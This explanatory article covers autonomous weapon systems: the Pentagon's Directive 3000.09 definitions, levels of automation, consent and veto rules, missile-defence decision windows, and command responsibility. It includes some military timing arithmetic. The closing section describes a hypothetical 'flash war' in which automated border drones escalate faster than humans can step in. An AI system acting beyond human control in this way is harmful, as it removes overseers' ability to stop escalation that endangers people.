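# Delegation of authority to automated weapon systems and who is responsible for what they do

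## What is handed over when a weapon is given authority?

An armed force delegates authority to an automated weapon when its members permit the weapon, in advance and within stated limits, to carry out part of an attack without further human approval. That part can be small, as when a missile steers itself for the last few seconds towards a ship that an officer has chosen, or it can be almost the whole attack, from the search to the explosion. An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. The idea is older than the current interest in artificial intelligence. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) mentions the Israeli Harpy drone, which from the early 1990s could detect, attack and destroy enemy radar transmitters, and which arguably fits that definition.

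Governments, lawyers and campaigners have argued about automated weapons for well over a decade, and much of the argument is about who is responsible when one kills people nobody meant to kill. The candidates include the operator, the commander who ordered the weapon's use, the engineers who built it, the officials who approved it and the state that sent it to war. The phrase "giving a weapon authority" makes the dispute harder to follow because it can mean that the machine performs a task, that it is permitted to perform it, or that a person is no longer to blame for the result.

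### One engagement, step by step

An engagement is a single use of force against a target, and soldiers call its steps the "kill chain". Armed forces divide the chain differently, but six steps are enough here: detect, track, identify, decide, fire and assess.

Suppose a drone is searching farmland for enemy tanks. Its sensor picks up something warm against cooler ground (detect). Software links successive readings into a single moving object (track). The software, or an analyst at a screen, compares the object with known vehicles and labels it an enemy tank (identify). A person or a machine then chooses to attack this object now, with this warhead (decide). The drone dives and explodes (fire). Afterwards, somebody has to find out whether it really was a tank, whether it is out of action and who else was nearby (assess).

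Deciding whether to attack is different in kind from the steps before and after it. Identifying a target is a question of fact with a right or wrong answer. The decision to attack also depends on things a sensor may not detect, such as whether the crew is trying to surrender or whether the likely harm to civilians is out of proportion to the military gain.

Machines can take every one of these steps in some form, though not always well. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, lists functions that a machine may perform even in a weapon that the department regards as only semi-autonomous. The machine may acquire, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the targets that the operator has selected, time the shot and guide the munition to its target. The list is open-ended but does not mention assessment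 after the strike. The department reserves only the selection of targets for the operator. The "decide" step is therefore divided, since a machine may choose the order and timing of attacks on the targets a person has selected.

Ukraine divided tasks between human operators and drones in Operation Spiderweb, its June 2025 quadcopter drone attack on airfields deep inside Russia. According to Just Security, operators selected the final target groups on their screens, while the drones could correct their course after losing the radio signal, identify and prioritise targets using onboard image recognition, and detonate on impact.

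### Task, authority and responsibility

A weapon may be able to perform a task that its users have not given it authority, or permission, to perform. The American company Anduril makes two drones, the Altius 600 and 700, that can carry out an entire mission unaided. Yet in a 2023 interview that Just Security cites, Anduril's chief executive said that once the drone has found a potential target, an operator must still make the final decision to attack or abort.

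When a weapon is given authority, a person who holds authority decides in advance that a certain output from the weapon's software will be enough to start an attack. The weapon itself does not hold authority as an officer does, since it has no rank and accepts no orders. That person gives the permission at a particular time, and it should have limits. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to complete their engagements within the time and area that commanders and operators intend, or else to break off or obtain further input from the operator.

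Under U.S. military doctrine, commanders who delegate authority remain responsible for the result. ADP 6-0, the U.S. Army's July 2019 doctrine on command, allows commanders to delegate authority but adds that "delegation does not absolve commanders of their responsibility to the higher echelon commander". An older Army manual, FM 6-0, states that commanders "cannot delegate responsibility". The U.S. Navy has the same rule for ships. In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, a chapter on the ethics of military AI, Lukas Filler gives the case of a captain who is asleep in her cabin when her ship negligently collides with another. The Navy still relieves her of command. Filler interprets this as removing captains who have not built a crew that can act responsibly without constant supervision, rather than punishing captains for every failure.

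In Army doctrine, "subordinates" means people. Filler extends the rule to machines, arguing that a commander who delegates execution to an automated system keeps all the responsibility. The Department of Defense takes the same position in its ethical principles for AI, under which its personnel exercise judgment and care "while remaining responsible for the development, deployment, and use of AI capabilities".

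When a commander delegates authority to a person, the subordinate takes on obligations in return. The U.S. Army holds subordinates accountable to their commander for how they use their authority, and it also expects them to notice when an order no longer suits the situation and to depart from it. A drone cannot answer to anyone for what it does, and any rules it has for breaking off an attack cover only the situations its designers thought of. The commander therefore remains fully responsible but loses some of the help a human subordinate would provide.

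Filler accepts this and concludes that the commander's burden grows. Commanders must exercise judgment earlier, when they set the permitted targets, the area and the other constraints, and they have to know the tool's limits. His example is an algorithm that learned in cities to flag certain behaviour as hostile and is then used in the countryside, where the same behaviour is part of ordinary civilian life. The machine works exactly as its makers specified, and Filler blames the person who relied on its certification without asking whether the setting had changed.

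That seems right where the commander could have seen the mismatch. It is less clear what to conclude about a commander who did ask, received a reasonable answer and was still surprised. Philosophers call this worry the "responsibility gap", in which blame seems due for a harm although no person meets the conditions for blame.

### Several meanings of "responsible"

If the drone over the farmland mistakes a tractor for a tank and kills the driver, several different claims about responsibility can be true at once.

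*Causal responsibility* for the death belongs to every person or thing that helped cause it. That includes the software's error, the launch, and perhaps a patch of fog.

*Moral responsibility* concerns who deserves blame. Most accounts hold a person responsible only if they could have known what was likely to happen and had some power to prevent it. These conditions rule out natural causes such as fog and, on the usual view, software.

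*Legal responsibility* exists where a legal rule attaches a consequence to the death, such as prison for a person or a duty of reparation for a state. It need not match moral blame. A state may owe compensation even if no individual acted immorally, and an officer may be careless without breaking any criminal law.

Responsibility can also concern either future or past conduct. Responsibility for future conduct is a duty to see that things go well, which means testing the weapon, training the crew, watching the screen and stopping the attack if necessary. Blame for past conduct often falls on someone because they neglected one of these duties. The sleeping captain was not steering the ship, but she was responsible beforehand for how the watch would behave in her absence.

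Army doctrine mainly settles who answers to whom inside the chain of command. A court would not necessarily convict the person who is answerable under doctrine, and that person may not deserve moral blame. Good records do not settle legal guilt or moral blame either. Filler distinguishes traceability, the ability to reconstruct from logs how a system reached its output, from accountability, which places a duty to answer on a human being. A perfect log of the tractor strike would show what caused it and provide some evidence of what people knew, but someone would still have to judge those people.

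### The American definitions and the "loop"

There is no agreed international definition of an autonomous weapon. Much of the common vocabulary comes from Directive 3000.09, which classifies weapons by the operator's role rather than by how sophisticated the software is.

The Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further ...". The 2012 version of the definition said "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted this change, but also that the new text defines an operator as a person, so a computer program cannot fill the role.

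An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is still an autonomous weapon, because it selects and attacks targets without waiting for an operator. Its design lets operators intervene and end engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

The Department of Defense defines a semi-autonomous weapon system as one "intended to only engage" targets that an operator has selected, either singly or as a "specific target group". A specific target group is a particular formation of tanks or flight of aircraft, not a general class, so a weapon ordered to attack any tank of a certain model would not qualify. The category does include "fire and forget" missiles that find their target only after launch. For these, the department relies on tactics and procedures to maximize the chance that only the chosen target is in view when the missile's seeker switches on.

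The definitions use different criteria. An autonomous weapon is one that *can* act alone, while a semi-autonomous weapon is one that people *intend* to use only on targets they have picked. Drones like the Altius can fit the first definition because of their engineering and the second because of their users' orders. New orders could therefore move a drone from one category to the other without any change to the drone itself.

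A further difficulty arises when the target is a group. In an example from Just Security, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter to find cover before the swarm arrives. If the drones then hunt the tanks one by one, it is uncertain whether they are still attacking the group the commander selected. It is equally uncertain whether the commander would bear command responsibility (criminal liability for the crimes of subordinates) if the hunt broke the laws of war.

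Academic writers more often place the person in relation to a "loop" of decisions. The match with the American categories is rough.

| Position of the person | Nearest US category | The person's role | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Semi-autonomous | Must approve each engagement | No attack |
| On the loop | Operator-supervised autonomous | Watches, and can stop an engagement | The attack goes ahead |
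| Out of the loop | Autonomous, without supervision | Activates the weapon, and can then neither approve nor stop | The attack goes ahead |

Categories such as "semi-autonomous" are rough. A fire-and-forget missile counts as semi-autonomous because a person chose the target, even though that person may be unable to call it back after launch. Engineers also use finer scales, called levels of automation, which rate each step separately.

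These definitions may change. A presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered a revision, and a week later, in June 2026, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the Secretary of Defense about the risks of rushing it. The memorandum allowed 90 days for the update, according to the summary in Small Wars Journal (2026), and the aims included making sure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command. The 90 days ended in early September 2026. The wording above dates from January 2023.

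### Software that only advises

A decision-support system does not fire weapons; it proposes targets or actions, which a person is meant to accept, change or reject. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 covers only weapon systems, so a separate program that draws up a list of targets appears to fall outside it. The directive does cover a program built into a missile launcher that points out targets, although the two programs may do much the same work at the same step of the chain.

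Just Security describes plans by the company Scale AI for "agentic warfare", in which AI systems would plan, test and carry out actions in several steps while offering commanders courses of action. According to Just Security, it is unclear where these systems would fit among the Pentagon's categories.

Filler worries more about a machine whose advice shapes a commander's judgment than about one that fires the weapon, because leaders who receive a confident prediction of an enemy attack may feel that the technology has compelled them to strike. He holds that trusting such a prediction without question is ethically no different from ordering fire on an unverified report. On that view, the fact that the tool is not classed as a weapon does not excuse the person who acts on its output.

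### Slowed and faster-than-human systems

Systems in any of these categories can differ in pace. A slowed system is one that people deliberately keep slow so that they can understand its output and intervene. The Altius drone is a modest example, if its operators use it as Anduril's chief executive described, making it wait for a person even though it could go straight from identifying a target to attacking it. The wait gives the operator a chance to think, but it does not guarantee that the operator understands what is on the screen or has enough time to find out.

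A faster-than-human system completes an engagement before a person could understand it and intervene. Such systems are most likely to be found in defence against what the Department of Defense calls "time-critical or saturation attacks", which arrive very quickly or in very large numbers. The department exempts operator-supervised weapons that protect bases and crewed vessels against these attacks from the senior review that other autonomous weapons must pass. For example, when a ship's defensive gun fires at a volley of incoming missiles, a sailor with a hand on the off switch is by definition on the loop. But the shot at any single missile may be over before the sailor realizes there was a decision to make. The sailor can then stop the gun from firing again, but has very little control over the shot just taken.

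"In the loop", "slowed" and "faster than human" describe a machine and the place of a person beside it, but they may not be enough to establish who must answer for a harm. The Altius operator makes the final decision on each attack, which suggests responsibility for a mistake, but may have had only three seconds and a blurred image to go on. The sailor might not make the final decision, but the sailor's captain may have switched the gun on with friendly aircraft overhead.

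## How are tasks divided between people and weapon systems?

The terms "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" describe three relationships between a person and a weapon, but most real systems need more than three categories. For example, an operator who studies twenty possible targets and chooses among them is in the loop, and so is one who presses a button to accept the only target on the screen. Engineers use longer scales to distinguish such cases, and many of those scales derive from a list that two researchers drew up for underwater robots.

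### Ten levels of automation

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control undersea vehicles from a distance, especially the vehicles' mechanical arms and sensors. Their ten levels describe how a person and a computer can share a single decision. Later writers mostly use a reworded version from 2000, which runs roughly as follows:

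1. The computer gives no help, and the person does everything.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one option.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, and always informs the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if the person asks.
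9. It acts, and informs the person only if its own program calls for that.
10. It decides everything and acts without regard to the person.

Up to level 4, the computer only advises. At level 5 it acts only if the person agrees, and at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes the action. In the 1978 wording of level 6, the computer tells the operator about the action in plenty of time to stop it, but the 2000 version allows only a "restricted" time. This difference is important for weapons because a veto is of little use if the operator has no time to use it.

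Levels 7 to 10 differ mainly in what the person learns afterwards. The list therefore ranks systems both by how much they decide and by how much they tell the person, which can vary independently. For example, a ship's gun that fires by itself may report every shot to a console, while a missile that a pilot aimed by hand may report nothing.

### A separate level for each stage

The ten levels mostly concern choosing and acting, but computers also help people find out what is going on. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore split the work into four stages and gave each its own level, from low to high:

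- gathering information, as when a radar sweeps the sky;
- analysing it, as when software predicts where an aircraft is heading;
- choosing what to do;
- carrying out the choice.

The steps of an attack fit these stages fairly well. Detecting and tracking are mostly gathering information, identifying is analysis, and deciding and firing are the last two stages. Assessing the damage starts the gathering again.

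A weapon then has four ratings instead of one, and the extra ratings can distinguish systems that look alike. Suppose two officers must each approve a missile launch. One has the radar picture, a lookout and a radio. The other has a screen on which software has already labelled the object "hostile". Both launches are rated level 5 for the choice, but the second officer is approving the software's conclusion and may have no independent way to check it.

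Parasuraman and his co-authors wanted to help designers decide which functions to automate, and how far. They warned that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity" and can give the operator new work in coordinating with the machine. They proposed that designers first ask how each level of automation affects the operator's workload, awareness, trust and skill, and then ask how reliable the machine is and how serious the consequences of its errors would be. Where those consequences are serious, this approach leads to more caution about automating decisions than about automating the search for information.

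Four ratings still describe only who performs the work. They leave out who set the ratings, and when.

### Scales made for weapons

Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist and critic of autonomous weapons, reduced the ten levels to five in a 2016 chapter on human supervision of weapons. At level 1, a person deliberates about a target before starting any attack. At level 2, a program lists targets and a person chooses among them. At level 3, the program selects the target and a person must approve it. At level 4, the program selects the target and a person has only a limited time to veto it. At level 5, no person is involved. Sharkey accepts level 1, and level 2 if the person has the time and information to think. He rejects level 3 because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when available evidence contradicts it. He also rejects levels 4 and 5.

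In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini adopt Sharkey's scale but change its last two levels. At their level 4, a supervisor can override the program and abort the attack, and they mention no time limit for doing so. At their level 5, the program attacks without further human involvement, based on goals that people set when they planned the mission or activated the weapon.

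"Meaningful human control" is the demand that people keep enough knowledge, time and power over a weapon to direct its use and answer for it. The British group Article 36 began promoting the phrase in 2013, and its ambiguity helped make it popular with diplomats. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) calls "meaningful" overly vague and proposes "mindful" instead, to stress deliberate, conscious judgment.

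For Amoroso and Tamburrini, human control has three jobs. It should catch malfunctions before they kill civilians, keep someone legally answerable, and leave decisions about people's lives to a moral agent. They doubt that one level can do this for every weapon. A uniform strict rule would ban defensive systems that hardly anyone objects to. The Dutch government's approach, which locates control in the commander's planning, seems to them too loose for a weapon that looks for targets of opportunity among civilians. They propose a strict default with exceptions that states would have to agree on internationally:

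| Kind of use | Least human control allowed | Reason or example |
|---|---|---|
| Any attack without an agreed exception | A person selects the target, or chooses among targets a program suggests (levels 1 and 2) | The default |
| Planned attack on a known, mapped target | A person approves (level 3) | People chose the target earlier, and the operator confirms that nothing relevant has changed |
| Attack where there are no civilians, such as the high seas or a desert | A person approves (level 3) | The operator can check for enemies who are wounded or surrendering |
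| Defence of occupied sites or vehicles against shells and rockets | A person supervises and can abort (level 4) | The US Phalanx gun, Israel's Iron Dome, Germany's MANTIS |
| Attack with no human involvement after activation (level 5) | Not allowed | Incompatible with meaningful control |

A weapon's behaviour is harder to predict if it loiters over an area, learns its own decision rules or flies in a swarm. Amoroso and Tamburrini take that as a strong reason to return to the default rather than make an exception.

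Guided missiles are hard to place on this scale. An operator may fire a salvo at a line of tanks and let each missile pick its own target. Amoroso and Tamburrini put the salvo at level 1 because the operator ordered the destruction of that specific line of tanks, even though the missiles' choice of targets looks like level 5. They judge the British Brimstone missile differently when it searches a "kill box", an area the operator has marked out, for anything that fits its target description. They call this a borderline case but would not make an exception for it. The original Brimstone had only an autonomous mode, which did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, and in 2007 the Royal Air Force issued an urgent requirement for a version that let a person select the target by laser.

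The missiles in the salvo and the missile in the kill box do much the same thing in flight. The level depends on how precisely a person described the target before launch.

### Consent and veto

A consent rule requires a person to approve an attack before it happens, while a veto rule lets the attack go ahead unless a person objects. If the operator has plenty of time and pays attention, the two rules should usually give the same result, because an operator who would refuse consent would also use a veto.

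Consent and veto lead to different outcomes when the operator doesn't answer in time. Suppose software on a ship proposes to shoot at a fast object, and the last useful moment to fire is ten seconds away. Those ten seconds are the decision window, the time from when a person can first know of a proposed engagement until they can no longer change it. The officer needs fifteen seconds to check whether the object is a friendly aircraft. If the system requires consent, the ship holds fire, and if the object is a missile, it may hit. If the officer has only a veto, the ship fires, and if the object is a friendly aircraft, its crew may die. The officer behaves the same way in both cases, so whoever chose the rule decided whether the ship would fire without an answer.

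A little arithmetic shows when each default makes sense. Let *p* be the probability that the object is a missile, *M* the harm if a real missile gets through, and *W* the harm of shooting down something innocent. Firing by default causes less expected harm when

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *W*, or equivalently *p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*).

If the two harms are equal, the default should be to fire once the object is more likely than not to be a missile. If the wrongful shot would be nine times as bad, the probability, *p*, must exceed 90 percent. A low, fast object heading straight for a warship in wartime might pass that test, while a warm shape on farmland usually would not. The calculation omits a good deal, including the legal ban on attacking civilians, which applies whatever the result. It also treats *p* as known, although errors often come from a bad estimate of *p*.

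An operator may also fail to respond because they are looking elsewhere or because the enemy has jammed the radio link. Once contact is lost, a drone that needs consent cannot attack, but a drone under a veto rule still can, even though nobody can stop it. Armies therefore have a military reason to stop requiring consent. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, describes the link to the operator as the one weakness that nearly all current unmanned systems share. Without that link, most drift off course or crash.

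Amoroso and Tamburrini accept the veto only for defence, but a veto is hardest to use in defence against rockets. They concede in a footnote that some defensive functions may be too fast for a person to follow, and suggest special displays, such as ones that use colour to show how closely an object resembles a known projectile. If the supervisor cannot react in time to stop a particular shot, the veto does not justify that shot. A better justification is that shells and rockets carry no people, but this holds only if the system has identified its target correctly.

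### One ship, several modes

A ship's air-defence system shows how the division can change while the hardware stays the same. In a simplified version with three modes, the work might fall like this:

| Step | Manual | Semi-automatic | Fully automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect and track | Radar and software, with the crew watching | The same | The same |
| Identify | Crew, using radar data and radio calls | Software proposes, crew confirm | Software, using criteria the crew entered earlier |
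| Decide | An officer picks the target and weapon | Software proposes both, an officer consents | Software, unless an officer vetoes |
| Fire | Crew | System, after consent | System |
| Assess | Crew, using radar | Crew and software | Software may fire again, and the crew can stop it |
| If the officer does nothing | No shot | No shot | The ship fires |

In each column the captain, or an officer acting for the captain, chose the mode.

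The US Navy's Aegis system, which links a warship's radar, computers and missiles, has four settings that divide tasks differently between the crew and the system. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes them in *Army of None* (2018). In Manual, a person directs each engagement. In Semi-Auto, the system works out how to hit an object on the radar, but a person decides whether to fire. Auto SM automates more of the preparation but, despite its name, still requires a person to take action before the ship fires a missile. In Auto-Special, Aegis fires at anything that meets preset criteria without further permission, though the crew can intervene to stop it.

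On the ten-level scale, Semi-Auto and Auto SM belong at level 5. Auto-Special is around level 6 or 7, depending on whether the crew learns of a shot early enough to prevent it. On the four-stage model, information gathering is highly automated in all four settings, and they differ most in who makes the choice.

Suppose the ship shoots down a friendly aircraft. In Semi-Auto, an officer looked at that object and agreed to fire, so investigators would start with what the officer saw and how long the officer had. In Auto-Special, perhaps nobody made a decision about that aircraft. The captain decided earlier to turn the mode on, and members of the crew decided which speeds, heights and directions would count as a threat. Investigators would have to ask whether they could have foreseen that a friendly aircraft might match, and whether anyone at a console had a real chance to stop the shot. The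 mode helps investigators work out where to look for a decision, but a human decision to fire can still be wrong, as it was when the crew of the Aegis cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

### Should anyone use levels at all?

The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) recommended against defining levels of autonomy. The Board, which advises the Pentagon on science and technology, told the department in its briefing slides to "abandon efforts to define" them because one system performs many functions at once, and the division of work changes between tasks and between phases of a mission. For example, a captain might let a ship fire automatically at missiles from the north but require consent for anything from the south, where airliners fly, so no single level would describe the ship.

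The Board proposed a three-part framework in place of levels, and *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015) still included it three years later. Designers would ask which decisions belong to people at each rank, from the operator of one vehicle to the commander of the mission, how that division changes during the mission, and what they give up when they move work from a person to a machine or back. The Board also thought the department was underusing autonomy and should employ it more aggressively, according to *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged*, a summary from the Federation of American Scientists.

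Another difficulty with levels is that the scales refer to "the human" as if only one person were involved, which matters more for blame than for design. Bondar and Mande report that a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike with a single small drone needs three to six people, including a pilot, someone watching the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides whether to attack. The statement "a human approved the target" could be true of such a strike without establishing whether that person had seen the evidence.

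Defenders of levels can reply that one machine can have several levels. The four-stage model already allows several ratings at once, and Amoroso and Tamburrini assign a level to each use of a weapon, so the captain's northern and southern rules would count as two uses, each with its own level. This answers much of the Board's complaint, but it requires many more ratings.

They can also point to evidence that the degree of automation affects how people perform. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes an experiment in which thirty people did a simulated control task at various levels of automation, which occasionally failed. Performance improved most when the computer carried out the actions, but only while the automation worked. When it failed, people who had left the actions to the computer recovered less well. People also performed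 worse when they shared the work of generating options with the computer than when either did it alone. The experiment came thirteen years before the Board's report and did not involve weapons, so it cannot settle the dispute. But it suggests that designers lose something if they stop comparing levels, because more human involvement was not always better and the effect depended on which part of the task people kept.

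The Board seems right about labels for whole systems. Calling a drone "level 4" means almost nothing without the mission and the orders, but an investigator can check whether the operator had a veto over a particular strike.

### The 2026 dispute over the Pentagon's definitions

The Pentagon has its own categories, which differ from both the ten-level scale and the Board's framework. According to Lawfare, Directive 3000.09 determines which systems need an extra review before development. Changing the definition of "autonomous weapon system" would therefore change which weapons get that review. Lawfare also points out that the directive bans no type of weapon, contrary to a common belief inside and outside the department.

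In his Just Security article, Noah Tan favors updating the definitions rather than replacing them. It is unclear how the present wording applies to his examples of a swarm that pursues scattered tanks and software that plans operations in several steps. A weapon that merely has better software may not need a new category.

Bondar and Mande want a bigger change. The definition CSIS proposes would keep the directive's test for an autonomous weapon but also apply it to software, even software on a server far from any munition. Bondar and Mande argue that people still read the directive as a policy about drones and missiles, although the software that directs these weapons increasingly makes the important choices. Ukraine's Delta system, for example, combines reports from drones, satellites, acoustic sensors and civilians, and helps coordinate the drones that now fly about 80 percent of strike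 missions.

That seems a sensible reading of a definition that depends on function. But Bondar and Mande also write that the directive should cover any military agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction", which is much broader than covering only systems that select and engage targets without intervention. The broader test would include programs that only recommend targets, since a recommendation can lead to a kill when an officer accepts it, along with a large amount of ordinary military software.

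Their paper also shows how imprecise the vocabulary is. It states that nobody has fielded a drone with true onboard autonomy from start to finish, but later says that Russia is already fielding "fully autonomous systems". In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 directive at the Pentagon, says that nobody knows what "fully autonomous weapons" means. He is criticizing the AI company Anthropic's use of the phrase, though he finds its position otherwise reasonable.

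Officials are no more consistent. In *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defense official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". If being in the loop means approving each engagement, this contradicts the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon. The official may have meant only that a person always decides to use the weapon, which is a much weaker assurance and would be true of Auto-Special. The same official said the operator and the chain of command are responsible, not the software, but didn't say how responsibility is divided between them.

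The Washington Examiner's opinion article *Trump's AI mandate* argues that a better definition would not be enough and that the Pentagon should build human control into the systems themselves. Under the June 2026 memorandum that ordered the directive's revision, commanders, directors and agency heads at every level remain accountable for meeting the memorandum's obligations, whichever category a system belongs to, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The memorandum also requires a review of the directive every year after the first update. The government had not published that update by late September, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report on the UN weapons talks (2026), which cited the *Washington Post*.

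## When does a weapon act faster than people can follow?

When a missile is approaching a warship, the crew may have a minute to consider whether to shoot at it, or almost no time at all. That time depends on how far away the radar first detects the missile, how fast the missile flies and how long the ship's equipment takes to respond, as well as on the speed of the ship's own weapon.

### A budget in seconds

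The curve of the Earth hides a low-flying missile until it is fairly close. Huising (2024), in *Kinematic Analysis of the Standard Missile-2 Block IIIA Surface-to-Air Missile*, gives a formula for the distance at which a ship's radar can first see a flying target. With the Earth's radius filled in, it becomes

distance in km = 4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height),

where both heights are in metres. The formula treats the Earth's radius as a third larger than it is, because the atmosphere bends radar waves and lets the radar see slightly past the visible horizon.

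A radar 20 metres above the sea first detects a missile flying at 5 metres from about 28 km away. At 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, the missile reaches the ship in about 92 seconds. At 850 metres per second, it takes about 33 seconds. Doubling the radar's height to 40 metres adds less than 8 km to the detection range.

The crew cannot spend all of this time deciding. The radar needs some of it to detect the missile and track it long enough to establish its course, and the ship's interceptor missile needs some to reach it. The intercept also should not happen too close to the ship. Ousborne warns in *Ship Self-Defense Against Air Threats* (1993) that debris from a very short-range intercept can damage the ship.

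Suppose, for illustration, that detection and tracking take 10 seconds, the interceptor must meet the missile at least 4 km away, and the interceptor averages 800 metres per second. CSIS lists a speed of Mach 4, or roughly 1,360 metres per second at sea level, for the Evolved Seasparrow, a widely used ship-launched interceptor. The average over a short flight is lower because an interceptor starts from rest.

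| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 850 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| From first sight until the missile is 4 km away | 79 s | 28 s |
| Less detection and tracking | 10 s | 10 s |
| Less the interceptor's flight | 5 s | 5 s |
| Decision window | 64 s | 13 s |

An officer who needs fifteen seconds to check whether the object is a friendly aircraft has time to do so against the slower missile but not the faster one, even though the ship, its software and its crew are the same. Whether a weapon acts faster than people can follow therefore depends more on the encounter than on the weapon.

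The crew has even less time to decide if the captain wants to leave time for a second shot in case the first misses. If it takes three seconds to see the miss, the crew would have about 53 seconds to decide on the first shot at the slower missile. Against the faster missile, they would have to fire about four seconds before the radar had finished tracking it.

Published figures for real threats are of the same order. QinetiQ's *Aerial targets*, a sales page from a maker of practice targets, says the usual reaction time against sea-skimming missiles flying at Mach 2 to 4 is under a minute. A missile that flies higher comes into view sooner. According to the BBC's *On board HMS Diamond as it faces Houthi attacks* (2024), the British destroyer's crew had two minutes to judge whether a missile travelling at over three times the speed of sound threatened them or nearby merchant ships. A missile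 at that speed covers more than 100 km in two minutes, so the crew must have learned of it long before a sea-skimmer would have appeared.

The American destroyer *Carney*'s engagements with anti-ship ballistic missiles that Houthi forces fired from Yemen lasted "nine to 20 seconds" from start to finish, its commander, Jeremy Robertson, said in Stancy's *Inside the USS Carney’s harrowing and unprecedented deployment*. He also said that the crew used pre-planned responses. A trained crew can carry out such a response in nine seconds but can hardly reconsider it in that time.

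Ousborne adds that ships near a coast have shorter warning times because hostile shores are closer. The crew has less time to identify an object, and identification is harder because the sky and sea are full of airliners and merchant ships.

### Who sets the deadline?

People may have little time to decide because an enemy missile is approaching, or because their organisation presses them to keep up with a machine. In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) call the first "inherent" and the second "induced" scarcity of time. Both of their examples involve software that advises people. One is nuclear warning, where the missiles may land within half an hour, and the other is the reported Israeli use of programs such as Lavender to list targets in Gaza.

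Induced scarcity begins when software proposes targets faster than people can check them. If two reviewers each work ten hours a day and the software proposes 100 targets a day, they can spend twelve minutes on each. At 600 targets a day, they have two minutes. The enemy did not cause this shortage of time, and the commander could relieve it by adding reviewers or letting some proposals wait. In the press accounts that Amoroso and colleagues cite, an anonymous source said that superiors instead judged reviewers by how many targets they produced.

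If taking another minute would let a missile hit the ship, the deadline comes from the threat, but if it would only make a list of targets longer, the organisation set the deadline. Many cases are mixed. A mobile rocket launcher may drive away while an officer is checking it, and how much the delay matters then depends on what the launcher would have done next. Even when a ship has only 13 seconds to respond, that may be partly because an admiral sent it close to a hostile shore.

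Competition between armies can also make people hurry. Amoroso and colleagues argue that fear of falling behind already influences military doctrine. Companies advertise speed too. Devitt's *Meaningful Human Command* (2023) quotes Anduril's promise that its Lattice software lets soldiers "move with machine speed". Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, expect success to add to the pressure, because commanders will want more of any software that helps. They expect people to move from deciding to supervising, and finally to only being able to switch the system off. They call this inevitable unless a treaty prevents it. That seems too strong, because a commander can refuse to cut checking time to increase output.

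Blame depends partly on where the deadline came from. A lack of time may excuse a sailor facing a supersonic missile. It may also excuse a reviewer whose superiors demanded a decision every two minutes, but it is a poor excuse for the superiors.

### What limits the risk of fast weapons

The clearest examples of weapons that act faster than people can follow are the close-in guns and interceptors that protect ships and bases. The Phalanx, a ship's last layer of defence, is a 20-millimetre gun that fires up to 4,500 rounds a minute. In January 2024, the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx to destroy a missile that had come within a nautical mile, according to Navy Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024). A missile travelling at 300 metres per second covers that distance in about six seconds. The official who confirmed the incident would not say why the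 ship's longer-range weapons had not stopped the missile, but a retired captain suggested that it might have been flying too low for the crew to see it earlier.

Laurent Gisel of the International Committee of the Red Cross considers the risk from autonomous weapons relatively limited when they are used on the high seas against missiles with identifiable signatures (Head Topics, *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons*). Few civilian objects fly low, very fast and straight at a warship. A close-in gun can also only hit targets within a small area around the ship.

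Supervision gives less protection than these two limits because the crew cannot investigate a target in six seconds. It is more useful before the attack, when the crew can see an airliner approaching and switch the gun to a mode that requires consent.

The same speed would be more dangerous in a weapon with a wider choice of targets. Gisel's example is a loitering munition, which circles an area until it detects an enemy radar and then dives onto it. The radar may stand on a structure that civilians also use. The munition's final dive may take no longer than a burst from the Phalanx, but the munition has searched a larger area for a target that the enemy can place among civilians.

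Navies also have limited experience against the fastest missiles. Janes reports that HMS *Dragon* destroyed a supersonic sea-skimming target during a 2025 exercise. The Royal Navy described this as its first engagement of a supersonic missile threat.

### When two fast systems meet

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes what might happen if several countries automated their defences. In this scenario, which the paper calls a "flash war", an error sets off attacks and counter-attacks too quickly for people to step in.

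Two states could station armed drones along their shared border and instruct them to strike any launcher that fires on them. If a faulty sensor led one drone to shoot at a harmless object on the other side, the other state's drones would detect the shot and strike that drone's base, and the first state's drones would respond to that strike. Each attack would trigger the next, even though every drone was following its instructions.

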